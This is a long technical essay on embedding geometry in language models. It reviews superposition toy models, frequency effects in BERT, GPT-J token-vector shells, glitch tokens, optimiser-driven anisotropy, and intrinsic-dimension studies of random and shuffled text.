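Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied competition for room in networks small enough to draw. They treated an input as a list of n features, which are properties such as "this word refers to Martin Luther King". Each feature is zero with probability S and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list x into m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and then tries to rebuild it:

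h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Wᵢ, the i-th column of W, is the direction that represents feature i in the compressed space. The loss is the sum of Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², where Iᵢ is the importance the experimenters gave to feature i.

When features are active most of the time, the trained network gives the m most important ones directions at right angles and drops the rest. When features are rarely active, it fits in more than m by letting their directions overlap, which Elhage and colleagues call superposition. The price is interference, since one active feature slightly activates the outputs of others, but the ReLU and a negative b remove small amounts of it. They measured the room a feature gets as

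Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

where Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ rescaled to length one. This dimensionality is 1 for a feature with a dimension to itself, ½ for each of two features that point in opposite directions, and 0 for a feature the network has dropped.

"Toy Models of Superposition" describes an experiment that put five equally important features into two dimensions, each active 5% of the time. Their directions formed a regular pentagon, giving each feature two fifths of a dimension. Making one feature more frequent pushed the other four away from it. Making it rarer brought them closer, and once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the rest, its vector dropped to zero and the other four formed two pairs of opposite directions. The quantisation law reduces the room for rare data much less, since in two dimensions data 2.5 times rarer than the rest would still get about 63% as many code points.

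Rare features get less room because representing a feature helps the network only when that feature is active, while other features interfere with its output whenever they are active. Making a feature rarer reduces the benefit but not the interference.

Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, ran the model with 10,000 equally important features. When all the features were equally frequent and about 50 were active at a time, narrow networks represented some of them and dropped the rest, while networks above a critical width represented them all. That width grows roughly as E log(n/E), where E is the average number of active features. When frequencies differed, the networks represented the rarest features last and gave the more frequent ones more dimensions. The differences were mild, though. In one set of runs, the most frequent feature was about six times as frequent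 as the rarest, whereas word frequencies in real text differ by factors of millions. Guo and colleagues leave open whether the results extend to other architectures and losses.

A figure such as two fifths of a dimension also has no direct counterpart in a large model. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) notes that the related average, dimensions per feature, was never meant as a general measure of superposition.

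In the toy model, representing a feature that occurs only in nonsense and never in training doesn't reduce the loss, so training makes no room for it. But the loss doesn't force the feature's direction to zero either. It only requires the feature's output to stay at zero, which a sufficiently negative b ensures for any direction. The feature may therefore keep some of its random starting direction.

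But most gibberish doesn't need its own features, because a string of random tokens is just a new combination of familiar pieces. With 10,000 features and 50 active at a time, there are about 10¹³⁵ combinations, and real text uses a tiny fraction of them. If the feature directions are nearly at right angles, the average squared distance between two inputs depends on how much each feature varies and hardly at all on which features occur together. Scrambling the combinations, much as shuffling a text does, would barely change that average. The toy model therefore supports the idea that rare features get little room, but not the claim that strings built from familiar parts have a small spread.

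### Common and rare words in BERT

Older word embeddings, which gave each word one fixed vector, also carried information about word frequency. *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings* (2022) lists findings that a word's frequency correlates with its vector's length and that the vector can be used to predict whether the word is common or rare. It also examines whether undesirable properties of the embeddings themselves could explain such patterns.

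A single vector has no spread, so the more relevant measurements come from BERT, a 2018 model trained to fill in hidden words. BERT gives a word a different vector, called a contextual embedding, in every sentence, and a word's vectors form a cloud. In *Frequency-based Distortions in Contextualized Word Embeddings*, Zhou, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021) took ten Wikipedia sentences for each of 500 words, averaged BERT's last four layers at the word's position, and measured the radius of the smallest ball containing all ten vectors. Common words tended to have larger radii, with a correlation of r = 0.63 between the radius and the logarithm of the word's frequency in BERT's training text. In *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) repeated the measurement with 39,621 words and got 0.62. Every word contributed ten vectors, so sample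 size does not explain why common words have larger clouds.

Both papers note that in 768 dimensions, increasing a ball's radius by 1% multiplies its volume by over 2,000. That figure greatly overstates the difference in room, because ten points span at most nine dimensions, where a 1% larger radius adds only about 9% to the volume.

Common words also tend to have more meanings, which could spread their vectors regardless of frequency. For about 1,250 words from a standard test of word meaning, frequency alone explained 48% of the variance in radius and the number of dictionary senses alone explained 45%. Together they explained 58%, so frequency adds 13 percentage points to the number of senses alone.

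Scale is another possible explanation, but it can't be the whole one. Wannasuphoprasit, Zhou and Bollegala, in *Solving Cosine Similarity Underestimation between High Frequency Words by 2 Norm Discounting*, found that contextual embeddings of common words are longer, and lengthening every vector in a cloud enlarges the cloud. But the cosine between two vectors doesn't depend on their lengths, and Zhou and colleagues found lower cosines between two uses of a word when the word was more common, even if both uses had the same meaning.

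Zhou and colleagues also controlled for context by inserting country names into identical sentences, such as one about visiting a country to try its food. Names of African, Oceanian, Central American and Caribbean countries, which are generally rarer in the training text, still had radii 10–15% smaller than those of North American countries. A separate test with random words suggests that common words spread out more because their BERT vectors contain more information about the surrounding sentence. A simple classifier had to tell which of 30 sentences a word's vector came from. It erred 4.5% of the time for words with fewer than 1,000 occurrences in training, but less than 0.07% of the time for words with more than 100,000.

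The vectors of very common words spread over large regions, but these regions overlap heavily with those of other words. The 2021 study also trained classifiers to identify a word, out of 1,000 candidates, from one of its vectors. The classifiers misidentified 40% of vectors for words with over 10 million occurrences, compared with 3% for words with 100 to 1,000.

The differences between words' clouds depended much less on frequency. In *Richer Countries and Richer Representations*, Zhou, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022) found an average cosine similarity of 0.610 among the rarest tenth of country names and 0.582 among the most common tenth. Frequency explained only 8% of the variance in a name's average similarity to the others.

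BERT's tokeniser splits unfamiliar names into pieces, as it does with random characters. In the same study, whether rare names looked crowded or spread out depended on how the researchers combined these pieces. Split names were more similar to each other than whole names were when the researchers averaged the vectors of the pieces (0.668 against 0.628), but less similar when they used only the first piece (0.589 against 0.625). The choice of method could affect measurements of gibberish in the same way.

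Zhou and colleagues reported similar behaviour in a multilingual version of BERT and in RoBERTa, a 2019 model based on BERT and trained on more text. All of these models fill in masked words using context on both sides. Most current language models predict the next token from the preceding text alone, so the relation between frequency and spread may differ in them. Even for BERT, the results cover only real words in real sentences, so extending the trend from rare words to strings that never occur is a guess.

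### A hundred words for snow

In the discussion of mwatkins' post about GPT-J, DaemonicSigil imagined a language with a hundred words for snow. A writer's choice among them probably makes little difference to the rest of the text, so training would leave their vectors close together. Chris_Leong objected that a language with so many words for snow must treat it as important.

Both can be right, because a subject can be important even if the distinctions within it are not. Training may separate snow widely from rain and still crowd the hundred words for snow together. In the weighted quantisation law, p(x) would be high for talk of snow, while s(x) would be low for the choice of word. Similarly, the theorem on token prediction from the previous section shows that tokens that occur in the same contexts get the same vector when prediction is perfect.

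A similar crowding occurs in the toy model. When two features a and b tend to occur together and there is room for only one, the network represents their sum, (a + b)/√2, and drops their difference, (a − b)/√2. Several words for snow may well appear in the same article, in which case the sum would stand for "snow" and the difference for the choice between two of the words. The parallel is incomplete, because a writer uses only one of the words at any given position, and the toy network tends to point two features in opposite directions when only one can be active at a time. It does so because it is trained to rebuild its input exactly, which penalizes confusing the two words, whereas training to predict the next token does not require exact reconstruction.

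*Problems With Evaluation of Word Embeddings Using Word Similarity Tasks* (2016) described an ideal layout for older word embeddings, in which meaning determines position. A small number of common words would be spread evenly through the space, and the many rare words would cluster around related common ones. Rare words would then add almost nothing to the covering number at a coarse scale, even though they make up most of the vocabulary. The paper reports that real embeddings depart from this ideal because words of similar frequency lie closer together than their meanings justify.

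The number of strings of a given kind therefore tells us little about how much room that kind takes up. The 10⁹⁴ possible strings of 20 tokens could be like the words for snow, a huge set whose differences don't help with prediction. This supports the small-spread claim better than rarity does, but it applies only to differences that don't help with the task. Some differences do help, since a string's first few characters can reveal whether it is a web address, a password or a chemical formula.

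### Gibberish in the training text

Training data contains some gibberish. Web pages include hashes (strings of seemingly random digits that identify a file), images encoded as long runs of letters, tracking codes, and errors made by software that reads scanned books. So some kinds of gibberish have positive probability, and the losses apply to them.

Even when hashes are common, any particular hash is extremely rare. A typical hash has 40 digits with 16 options each, which allows about 10⁴⁸ hashes, so a model has almost certainly never seen a given new hash before. As with the serial number in the earlier example, recognising that it is inside a hash helps a language model predict the next token, but telling one hash from another doesn't help unless the hash recurs. Next-token training therefore rewards a model for giving hashes in general a place in the embedding space, but only weakly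 for spreading individual hashes out within that space.

A loss that requires a model to rebuild its input has the opposite effect. Under the quantisation law, a region with probability w and volume V gets a number of code points proportional to

w^(d/(d+2)) V^(2/(d+2))

If d is 10 and 0.1% of the data are hashes, spread evenly over a volume a thousand times that of the text, the hashes get about 1% of the code points, ten times their share of the data. Random data take many bits to store because they have no patterns to exploit, so a system that must reproduce them has to devote extra capacity to them.

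If scanning software regularly misreads "the" as "tbe", the misreading appears in the same contexts as the correct word, so training should move their embeddings close together. For prediction, "tbe" then works almost like a synonym for "the", even though readers might call it gibberish.

The BERT studies compared words within a fixed training corpus, and the toy networks were not trained on text, so neither tested what happens when the share of gibberish changes. One could train otherwise identical models on corpora with 0.1% and 1% hashes and compare how widely new hashes spread. With d = 10, the quantisation law predicts that the tenfold increase would raise the density of code points among hashes about 6.8 times relative to text. If room depends instead on usefulness for next-token prediction, the spread in the last layer should barely change once the model has learned to recognise a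 hash.

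## Why do token vectors leave most of their space empty?

The vacancy claim is true of token vectors, and they are the easiest case to check because a model has a fixed list of them and anyone with its weights can measure every one. GPT-J has 50,257 token vectors in 4,096 dimensions. If they all lay in a ball of radius 1 and each had a ball of radius 0.5 around it, the smaller balls would fill at most one part in 10¹²²⁸ of the larger one.

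A string of random tokens draws its vectors from the same rows of the embedding table as a novel does, so neither puts a vector in the gaps at the token level. The exclusion of nonsense therefore can't explain the gaps. The remaining questions are why the token vectors lie where they do and whether the gaps contain anything.

### Thin shells in GPT-J

mwatkins found that GPT-J's token vectors have lengths of about 2, nearly all between 1.74 and 2.24. If they pointed evenly in all directions, their mean would lie close to the origin, but it is 1.718 away. Most tokens are between 0.9 and 1.1 from the mean. About 500 are further out, and about 1,000 are closer, some as close as 0.06. Among ten million random pairs of tokens, the average distance was 1.419.

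The post first described the tokens as lying where two thin shells meet, one centred on the origin and the other on the mean, and suggested "a kind of repulsion" between tokens. In the comments, leogao objected that points from a single Gaussian cloud, where each coordinate is drawn independently from a bell curve, lie in the same thin shells. His example had 10,000 points in 1,000 dimensions, with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1 in every coordinate. The points lie about 100 from the origin and about 32 from their own mean.

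The squared distance of a point from the mean is the sum of 1,000 squared deviations that average 1 each. High and low values largely cancel, so the sum stays close to 1,000 and the distance close to √1,000, or about 31.6. Each coordinate has a mean of 3, so its square averages 3² + 1 = 10, and the distance from the origin is close to √10,000 = 100. Carl Feynman added that any other reference point would also give a thin shell, and mwatkins accepted the correction.

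GPT-J's numbers fit together in the same way. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, so Pythagoras' theorem approximately applies to a token's offset from the mean (1) and the mean's offset from the origin (1.718). It predicts a typical token vector length of √(1.718² + 1²) ≈ 1.99. For two tokens that each lie 1 from the mean in unrelated directions, it predicts a distance of √2 ≈ 1.414. The measured distance is 1.419, so repulsion between tokens isn't needed to explain it.

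In high dimensions, a Gaussian cloud is densest at its centre, but almost no points lie there because the region near the centre has so little volume. The points therefore form a thin shell around a nearly empty middle, even without any training.

However, the single Gaussian doesn't fit perfectly. If the cloud varies equally in all n dimensions, the standard deviation of the distances from the mean should be about 1/√(2n) of the average distance. A follow-up post, *What’s up with all the non-Mormons?*, lists this standard deviation and average distance for 16 models.

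| Model | Dimensions | Average distance from mean | Standard deviation, as share of average | Share expected for an even Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-small | 768 | 3.39 | 11.3% | 2.6% |
| StableLM 3b | 2,560 | 0.34 | 16.0% | 1.4% |
| GPT-J | 4,096 | 1.00 | 8.2% | 1.1% |
| Mistral 7b | 4,096 | 0.17 | 11.2% | 1.1% |
| Pythia 6.9b | 4,096 | 1.17 | 4.6% | 1.1% |

These shells are thin, but roughly four to eleven times thicker than an even Gaussian's. In GPT-J, about 1,500 tokens lie outside the range from 0.9 to 1.1. Such a Gaussian would put essentially no tokens there, because the edges of that range are nine standard deviations from its average. The mean token vector is also unusually long. Dmitry Vaintrob pointed out in the comments that the mean of many random vectors should be much shorter than the vectors themselves. High dimension is enough to explain why most of the space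 is empty, but it doesn't explain the outlying tokens or the displaced mean.

### Asking a model to define a gap

A language model will accept an input vector that belongs to no token. mwatkins inserted such vectors into a prompt that began "A typical definition of" and had GPT-J complete the definition. For the mean of the token vectors, the completion was "a person who is not a member of a group". mwatkins then tested 100 random points at each of 112 distances from the mean.

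Up to a distance of about 1, most answers were about belonging to a group. Between about 2 and 200, many described holes or small objects that were round, flat or sharp. The answers varied most at distances of 5 to 10, well outside the region where the tokens lie. Beyond about 500, most answers were again about belonging to a group.

The follow-up post extended the experiment to fifteen more models and found many of the same answers. Eight of the sixteen models gave the same definition word for word, describing someone outside the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints. In five models, definitions far from the mean broke down into nonsense and stray punctuation.

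Joseph Miller objected that the original analysis ignored layer normalisation, which rescales each vector to a standard length before a layer uses it, so that only the vector's direction matters. Ignoring layer normalisation's smaller adjustments, a random point at distance r from GPT-J's mean makes an angle with the mean's direction whose tangent is about r/1.718. That angle is 3 degrees at a distance of 0.1, 30 degrees at 1, 80 degrees at 10 and almost 90 degrees at 10,000. Moving from a distance of 10 to 10,000 changes the angle by only ten degrees, so it is unsurprising that the answers change little far from the mean.

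In reply, mwatkins prompted GPT-J to define an empty pair of quotation marks, using only ordinary tokens, and it output "A person who is a member of a group." Pythia 2.8b and 12b produced the definition about Latter-day Saints from the same kind of prompt. Layer normalisation of abnormal vectors therefore can't be necessary for these definitions, although it may still affect how they vary with distance.

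The reply also weakens the idea that the answers describe the gaps, because a model gives such answers even when no vector from a gap is present. Commenters on the follow-up post suggested simpler causes. One was that nearly always choosing the most likely next word leads from "a person who is not a member of" to a few stock endings. Another was that the model gets no information from the position of the undefined word, so it falls back on common patterns.

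GPT-J's answer also depends on the wording of the prompt, so it can't simply be the meaning of the region. At a distance of 0.1 from the mean, a prompt beginning "According to the dictionary" made GPT-J answer "'to be' or 'to become'" about 90% of the time, instead of mentioning a group.

Definitions near real tokens are more informative. When mwatkins moved the vector for "hatred" a short way in a chosen direction, GPT-J still defined it as a strong feeling of dislike. Larger displacements gave circular definitions and finally the stock answer about groups. A definition that depends on the vector and persists when the prompt changes is evidence that the model can use information from that location, while a stock answer shows only that the model extracted little from the vector. Neither indicates that the space between tokens was reserved for meaningful text during training, because the token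 table maps no string to it.

At later layers, strings may reach locations that hold no token vector, since GPT-J's hidden states have 4,096 coordinates, like its token vectors, and each layer adds its output to the vector it receives. Jan_Kulveit guessed that distances of 5 to 10 are typical of concepts that take several tokens to write, such as "spotted salamander". If so, many hidden states a few layers up could fall in a gap between token vectors.

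### Why token vectors lean to one side

The mean's distance from the origin is a form of anisotropy. Given the GPT-J measurements, the average cosine between two token vectors should be about 1.718²/1.99², or 0.75. In *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models*, Gao, He and colleagues (2019) found similar crowding in a translation model, where the cosine was positive for almost every pair of words. They described the vectors as lying in a narrow cone.

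Their explanation starts from the score w_z · h that token z gets from the hidden state h. In one step of plain gradient descent with step size η, the next-token loss changes the vector w_z by

η (y(z) − q(z)) h

where q(z) is the predicted probability of z, and y(z) is 1 if z actually came next and 0 otherwise. The correct token's vector moves toward h, and every other token's vector moves away from it. A rare token is almost always one of the others, so training pushes it away from nearly every hidden state.

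Training pushes the vectors of tokens that never come next in a shared direction if the hidden states all lie on one side of the origin. In two dimensions, suppose the hidden states for three contexts are (1, 1), (1, −1) and (2, 0). Moving a token's vector in the direction (−1, 0) lowers its score in all three. If the token never comes next, the loss keeps falling however far its vector moves that way. Gao and colleagues proved that such a direction exists exactly when the convex hull of the hidden states, the smallest convex region that contains them, does not contain the origin. They argued that layer normalisation makes this likely in practice.

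Gao and colleagues also extended the argument to rare tokens. Two rare tokens are absent from nearly all the same sentences, so they get nearly the same pushes and tend to end up close together. This supports part of the common account, because training does crowd rare tokens together. But this crowding was not an efficient use of the space in these experiments. When Gao and colleagues added a penalty for high cosines between token vectors, perplexity on a standard language-modelling test improved by 2.0 points.

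### The optimiser's part in the shift

The pushes alone can't move the mean token vector. Suppose a model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the first is correct. Their vectors change by 0.3ηh, −0.2ηh and −0.1ηh, which add up to zero. This is always true because the predicted probabilities add up to one. *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, 2025) points out that the mean therefore stays where it started under plain gradient descent.

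Most developers, however, use the Adam optimiser instead of plain gradient descent. Adam divides each update by a running estimate of the typical size of that parameter's gradients. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk found that the square of this size is roughly proportional to a token's frequency, so Adam multiplies the updates of a token that is 100 times rarer by a factor ten times as large. If the third token in the example is that much rarer than the other two, its change becomes −1.0ηh on the same relative scale. The three changes then add up to −0.9ηh, so the mean moves.

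To test this, they trained pairs of models that differed only in how Adam treated the token vectors. One model in each pair used Coupled Adam, which divides the updates of all tokens by a shared estimate. Across nine combinations of model size (up to 760 million parameters) and dataset size, Coupled Adam reduced the length of the mean token vector from 63–82% of the average token vector's length to 1–3%. For a model with 2.6 billion parameters trained on 210 billion tokens, it reduced this figure from 41% to 14%.

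The larger model's test loss was almost the same with standard Adam (2.131) as with the modified version (2.129). With only 52 billion training tokens, standard Adam did slightly better (2.257 against 2.273). Most of the shift is thus a by-product of how the optimiser scales its updates. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk suspected that the rest came from weight tying, which uses one table for both input and output token vectors, but they did not test this.

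The output vectors give an even clearer reason not to attribute the shift to the value of meaningful text. Subtracting their mean μ from each of them lowers every token's score by the same amount, μ · h. The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so the predictions and the loss don't change. Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg (2026), in *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining*, used this fact to stabilise training at high learning rates in models with up to 221 million parameters.

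Subtracting the mean from every token vector doesn't change the distances between them, so the covering number stays the same. Centring GPT-J's token vectors, for example, would lower their average cosine from about 0.75 to nearly zero, but they would take up exactly as much room as before. A high average cosine is therefore poor evidence that vectors take up little of their space.

The output mechanism's effect on input vectors depends on weight tying. In *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026) found that tied tables resemble the output tables of comparable untied models more than the input tables, because output gradients dominate early in training. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists Llama-3.2 and Gemma-3 as tied, and DeepSeek-V3-Base, Qwen3-32B and OLMo-2 as untied. In the untied models, the push on rare tokens acts directly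 only on the output vectors.

GPT-J also has separate tables, and mwatkins measured the input one. The displaced mean in GPT-J therefore needs another explanation.

### Crowding without rare tokens

Hidden states also crowd together, and rare tokens don't fully explain why. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, measured average cosines between hidden states in character and byte models, whose small vocabularies should largely avoid the problem of rare tokens. These models were still strongly anisotropic in at least one layer. The same was true of most speech and image transformers, while most convolutional image models were close to isotropic.

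Godey and colleagues attribute the crowding to self-attention, the step in which a transformer combines information from different positions. The model computes a query vector and a key vector at each position, and the dot product of a query and a key determines how much information passes between their positions. If the queries share a direction and the keys share a similar or opposite direction, the dot products can become large, which lets attention concentrate on a few positions. In checkpoints saved during a BERT model's training, the average queries and keys aligned this way as attention became more concentrated.

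They also passed random rows of an untrained token table through an untrained transformer block. The outputs had slightly higher cosine similarities to one another than the inputs did, so a little crowding appears even when an untrained network processes random-token gibberish.

"Inherent" may be too strong, though. MiT, one of the image transformers in their sample, seemed isotropic. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk also cite a 2024 study by Machina and Mercer, which found that large Pythia models were more isotropic than similar models and attributed this to their untied embedding tables. The evidence from attention still weakens the inference from crowding to meaning, because speech and image models show the same pattern without a division between words and gibberish.

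### Tokens that training barely touched

A few vocabulary entries, such as " SolidGoldMagikarp" and " RandomRedditorWithNo", hardly occur in the training text. They are known as glitch tokens because models often fail to repeat them when asked, and they are the closest single-token equivalent to nonsense strings. In a model with separate (untied) input and output embeddings, the vector of an input token that never occurs gets no gradient from the loss, so its position isn't learned.

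In GPT-J, the vectors at the most unusual distances from the mean mostly belong to glitch tokens. mwatkins reports a consensus that training moved these vectors very little from their random starting points. According to the follow-up post, the vector for "inventoryQuantity" is only 0.326 from the mean in GPT-J, but much further from it than average in GPT-2-small. A rule therefore couldn't find barely trained tokens by looking in the same region in every model.

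The consensus doesn't explain why some of GPT-J's glitch tokens lie close to the mean. If the token vectors started around the origin, as is usual, a vector that barely moved during training would now lie about 1.7 from the mean. A glitch token close to the mean must either have started near the mean's current position or have moved along with all the others. If training added the same offset to every vector, that would explain both these tokens and the mean's distance from the origin, but the distances alone can't confirm it.

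GPT-3 responded to several glitch tokens much as GPT-J responded to points in the gaps between its token vectors. When asked to define " SolidGoldMagikarp", GPT-3 answered "a person who is not a member of the dominant culture". A token can evidently be in the vocabulary without its vector carrying usable information.

### An uneven cloud

The occupied part of the space is irregular even after allowing for the displaced mean. *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis* estimated the dimension around each token by counting how many other tokens lie within a growing radius. On a smooth surface, this count should grow in a regular pattern, and the test flags tokens for which the count does not.

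The study examined GPT-2, Llemma 7B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B, and flagged between 33 and 68 tokens in each, or about one in a thousand. But passing the test doesn't show that a token's surroundings are smooth. The estimated dimension also varied widely within a model. At small radii in GPT-2, it was below 20 for a quarter of tokens and above 531 for another quarter. At larger radii, the median was 14.

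High estimates of dimension need caution. Llemma's median estimate at small radii was 4,096, the full number of coordinates. In a cloud of that dimension, increasing the radius by 1% would multiply the number of neighbours by about 10¹⁷, but Llemma has only 32,016 tokens. The estimate may be high mostly because a token's neighbours are all at nearly the same distance from it, as happens in high-dimensional clouds.

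The flagged tokens don't divide neatly into meaningful and meaningless ones. In Pythia, nearly all of them are word fragments or short sequences that mean little on their own. In GPT-2, they are tokens that can appear only at the start of a word. The paper suggests that multiple meanings also cause irregularities, as in "affect" and "monitor", which can be nouns or verbs. Another of its examples, "aunder", means nothing by itself but forms "launder" after an "l". Training on "launder" can therefore shape the vector of a fragment that looks like gibberish.

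## Where do random and shuffled strings land, and how widely do they spread?

A gibberish string has no row in a token table, but an encoder still gives it a vector, so researchers can compare thousands of such strings with real text. In a model that processes text letter by letter, random letters land largely apart from English words. In several larger language models, shuffled text varies in fewer independent directions than real text. Neither result directly measures how much room the nonsense takes up.

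### Random letters in CharacterBERT

CharacterBERT, a 2020 variant of BERT, builds a word's vector from its letters instead of splitting the word into tokens, so it gives "fsgnwy" a single vector, as it does "kitchen". In *Signal in Noise* (2022), Chu, Srinivasa Desikan and colleagues used it to compare 40,000 common English words with 40,000 random letter strings and 20,000 pseudowords. The random strings had the same mix of lengths as the words, so the two groups couldn't be told apart by length alone.

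The team trained a linear classifier, which divides the space with a flat boundary, on half of the words and half of the random strings. It classified 98.9% of the rest correctly. (If the listed errors, 363 words and 377 random strings, all come from the unseen half, the figure is nearer 98.2%.) In this model's 512 dimensions, a flat boundary can usually separate up to about 1,000 points however they are labeled, but not 40,000. The result therefore reflects a real difference in position between words and random strings, and the looser form of the separation claim, which allows some errors, holds for them in this model.

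Pseudowords fall between random strings and words. Chu and colleagues reduced the vectors to two dimensions and drew an axis from the random strings to the words, scaled from 0 to 1. The median position was 0.17 for random strings (standard deviation 0.11), 0.50 for pseudowords (0.15) and 0.75 for words (0.12).

They also reported a Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic for each pair of groups, which is the largest difference, at any point on the axis, between the shares of the two groups that lie below that point. If the statistic is D, a cut where the difference is largest correctly sorts an average of (1 + D)/2 of each group. The table applies this formula to their original map, made with the program UMAP, and to a second map made with t-SNE as a check.

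| Pair | Sorted correctly by the best cut, UMAP | Sorted correctly by the best cut, t-SNE |
|---|---|---|
| Words and random strings | 97% | 93% |
| Pseudowords and random strings | 92% | 88% |
| Words and pseudowords | 85% | 75% |

The classifier put 12,894 of the 20,000 pseudowords with the words, although pseudowords mean no more than random letters do. If the model separated strings by meaning, the classifier should have put nearly all of them with the random strings. The boundary seems to follow how closely a string resembles English spelling, and the classifier's mistakes on words are consistent with this. About three quarters of the words it misclassified as random strings were compounds or derived words, and another 19% were foreign or dialect words, such as "hibachi" and "doohickey".

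Spelling also affects where strings land within each group, so the random strings don't share a single location reserved for nonsense. Random strings that end in "s" form a cluster closer to the words than most other random strings are. Pseudowords that end in "ly", such as "mously", land near real adverbs. Longer random strings tend to lie further from the words, while some short ones with repeated letters, such as "obb", lie closer to the words than the pseudowords do.

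Simple letter statistics explain only part of this. Chu and colleagues trained a small statistical model on English words to estimate how likely each sequence of letters is. Its scores correlated with position on the axis among random strings (0.4), but hardly at all among words (0.007). The scores also separated words from random strings less clearly than the axis did.

These results cover only isolated strings of English letters and the model's last layer. Most current encoders split "fsgnwy" into several tokens that also occur in real text, and many are trained contrastively. Either difference could change where random letters land.

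### Reading spread off a map

On the map, the region of random strings has fewer visible clusters than the region of words. UMAP does not preserve volume, so neither this difference nor the areas of the two regions show how widely the strings spread in the embedding space.

The area of a region on a UMAP map depends mainly on how many points it contains and how they are linked. UMAP links each point to its nearest neighbours, weights each link by its length relative to the point's other links, and places strongly linked points close together on a plane. If every distance between random strings became ten times larger while the strings stayed apart from the words, each string would keep the same neighbours at the same relative distances, so the region would look much the same on the map. The standard deviations along the axis have the same limitation, since Chu and colleagues measured them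 on the map.

Points without clusters can also have any amount of spread. They may be packed evenly into a small ball or scattered evenly over a large sphere.

A classifier can separate words from random strings with high accuracy even if the two groups are equally spread out and in almost the same place. Suppose they form two Gaussian clouds in 512 dimensions, each with a standard deviation of 1 in every coordinate. If the centres of the clouds are about 4.6 apart, a flat boundary sorts 98.9% of the points correctly. Yet two words would typically be 32.0 apart, and a word and a random string 32.3. The classifier would succeed by adding up small differences across all the coordinates.

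The map does suggest a stronger separation than this. With such similar distances, a word's nearest neighbours would often be random strings, and UMAP would mix the two groups together. Instead, it placed them mostly in different regions, so a typical random string's nearest neighbours are probably other random strings. Measuring spread would require comparing average distances or covering numbers in the original 512-dimensional vectors. Chu and colleagues released their data and code, so this would take little work.

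### Shuffled text in five language models

The question of spread applies more directly to longer strings. *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (Cheng, Doimo and colleagues, 2024) studied OPT, Pythia, OLMo, Mistral and Llama 3, five language models released between 2022 and 2024. Each has 6.5 to 8 billion parameters, 32 layers and 4,096 coordinates in each hidden state.

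The team took 50,000 sequences of 20 tokens from each of three text collections: novels, Wikipedia articles and the Pile, a mixture of many sources. They ran each sequence through a model and kept the hidden state of its last token at every layer, which gave one point per sequence at each layer. For comparison, they shuffled all the tokens in a collection and cut the result into sequences of 20, so the tokens in a shuffled sequence may each come from a different passage.

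They then estimated the intrinsic dimension of each cloud from the distances between neighbouring points. In a cloud of dimension d, the number of neighbours within a distance r grows as rᵈ. Doubling the number of neighbours from k to 2k therefore increases the distance needed to reach them by a factor of about

r₂ₖ / rₖ ≈ 2^(1/d)

On a flat sheet, a point's 64th nearest neighbour is about 41% further away than its 32nd. In 10 dimensions it is only 7% further, and in 40 dimensions less than 2%. Such small differences make high dimensions hard to estimate precisely.

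For real text, the dimension was on the order of 10, far below the 4,096 coordinates available. It peaked in the early to middle layers, roughly between layers 7 and 20 in most models and between 17 and 23 in OPT. For shuffled text, it stayed low in every layer. Repeating the Pile experiment in Pythia and OPT with 128-token sequences gave a similar result.

The peak came from training. Untrained models had none, and it grew across successive Pythia checkpoints. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026) reproduced the peak for real text, using 100-word sequences from Wikipedia.

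Cheng and colleagues also trained small classifiers on the hidden states to see what information those states contain. In the layers around the peak, the classifiers became good at detecting swapped words and implausible sentences but worse at recovering a sentence's length or identifying particular words in it. The extra dimensions of real text may therefore reflect differences in grammar and meaning that shuffled text doesn't have. The words in shuffled text are harder to predict than those in prose, so shuffled text isn't a simpler input.

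The low dimension in the last layers also fits the earlier guess that a model predicts a similar broad mix of tokens after most nonsense strings. *The Randomness Floor* (2026) found that next-token predictions are slightly less concentrated after random characters than after an empty prompt, which is weak evidence that the mix is broad.

Cheng and colleagues chose k by eye for each combination of model and text, looking for a range in which the estimate was stable. Their values of k for real and shuffled text sometimes differed by a factor of four. This makes the comparison somewhat uncertain, but halving or doubling k barely changed the curves in their checks, so the choice of k probably doesn't explain the gap.

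### All the tokens of one document

Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, found that shuffling has the opposite effect when each cloud consists of the token representations from a single document. They cut 2,244 documents from the Pile to their first 1,024 tokens and estimated a separate dimension for each document from the hidden states at all 1,024 positions. They used Llama 3, Mistral, Pythia and OPT, in the same sizes as Cheng and colleagues.

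They cut the documents into blocks and put the blocks in random order. The mildest shuffle used four blocks of 256 tokens, and the most severe moved every token separately. Dimension again peaked in the early to middle layers, but this time the peak was higher for shuffled text. In one document that they shuffled to every degree, the peak rose with the amount of shuffling. The average over all 2,244 documents was also higher after a full shuffle, and two other methods of estimating dimension gave the same pattern.

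In a second experiment, Viswanathan and colleagues replaced between 10% and 100% of the words in Wikipedia text with random, unrelated ones, without changing the word order. In Llama 3, dimension was already higher with 10% of the words replaced, and most of the increase had occurred by about 50%. Unrelated words and broken word order therefore both raise the dimension within a document.

### How shuffling can have both effects

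Cheng and colleagues shuffled tokens across a whole collection, whereas Viswanathan and colleagues shuffled them only within each document, so a shuffled article about chess still contained mostly chess words. This difference could have explained the disagreement, because shuffling across a collection also removes differences in topic between sequences.

Another test by Viswanathan and colleagues makes this explanation unlikely. They took a 20-token passage from each of the same 2,244 documents, shuffled the tokens within each passage and used only the last token's hidden state. Shuffling still lowered the dimension, even though the words of each passage stayed together. The direction of the effect depends on which hidden states are included in the cloud.

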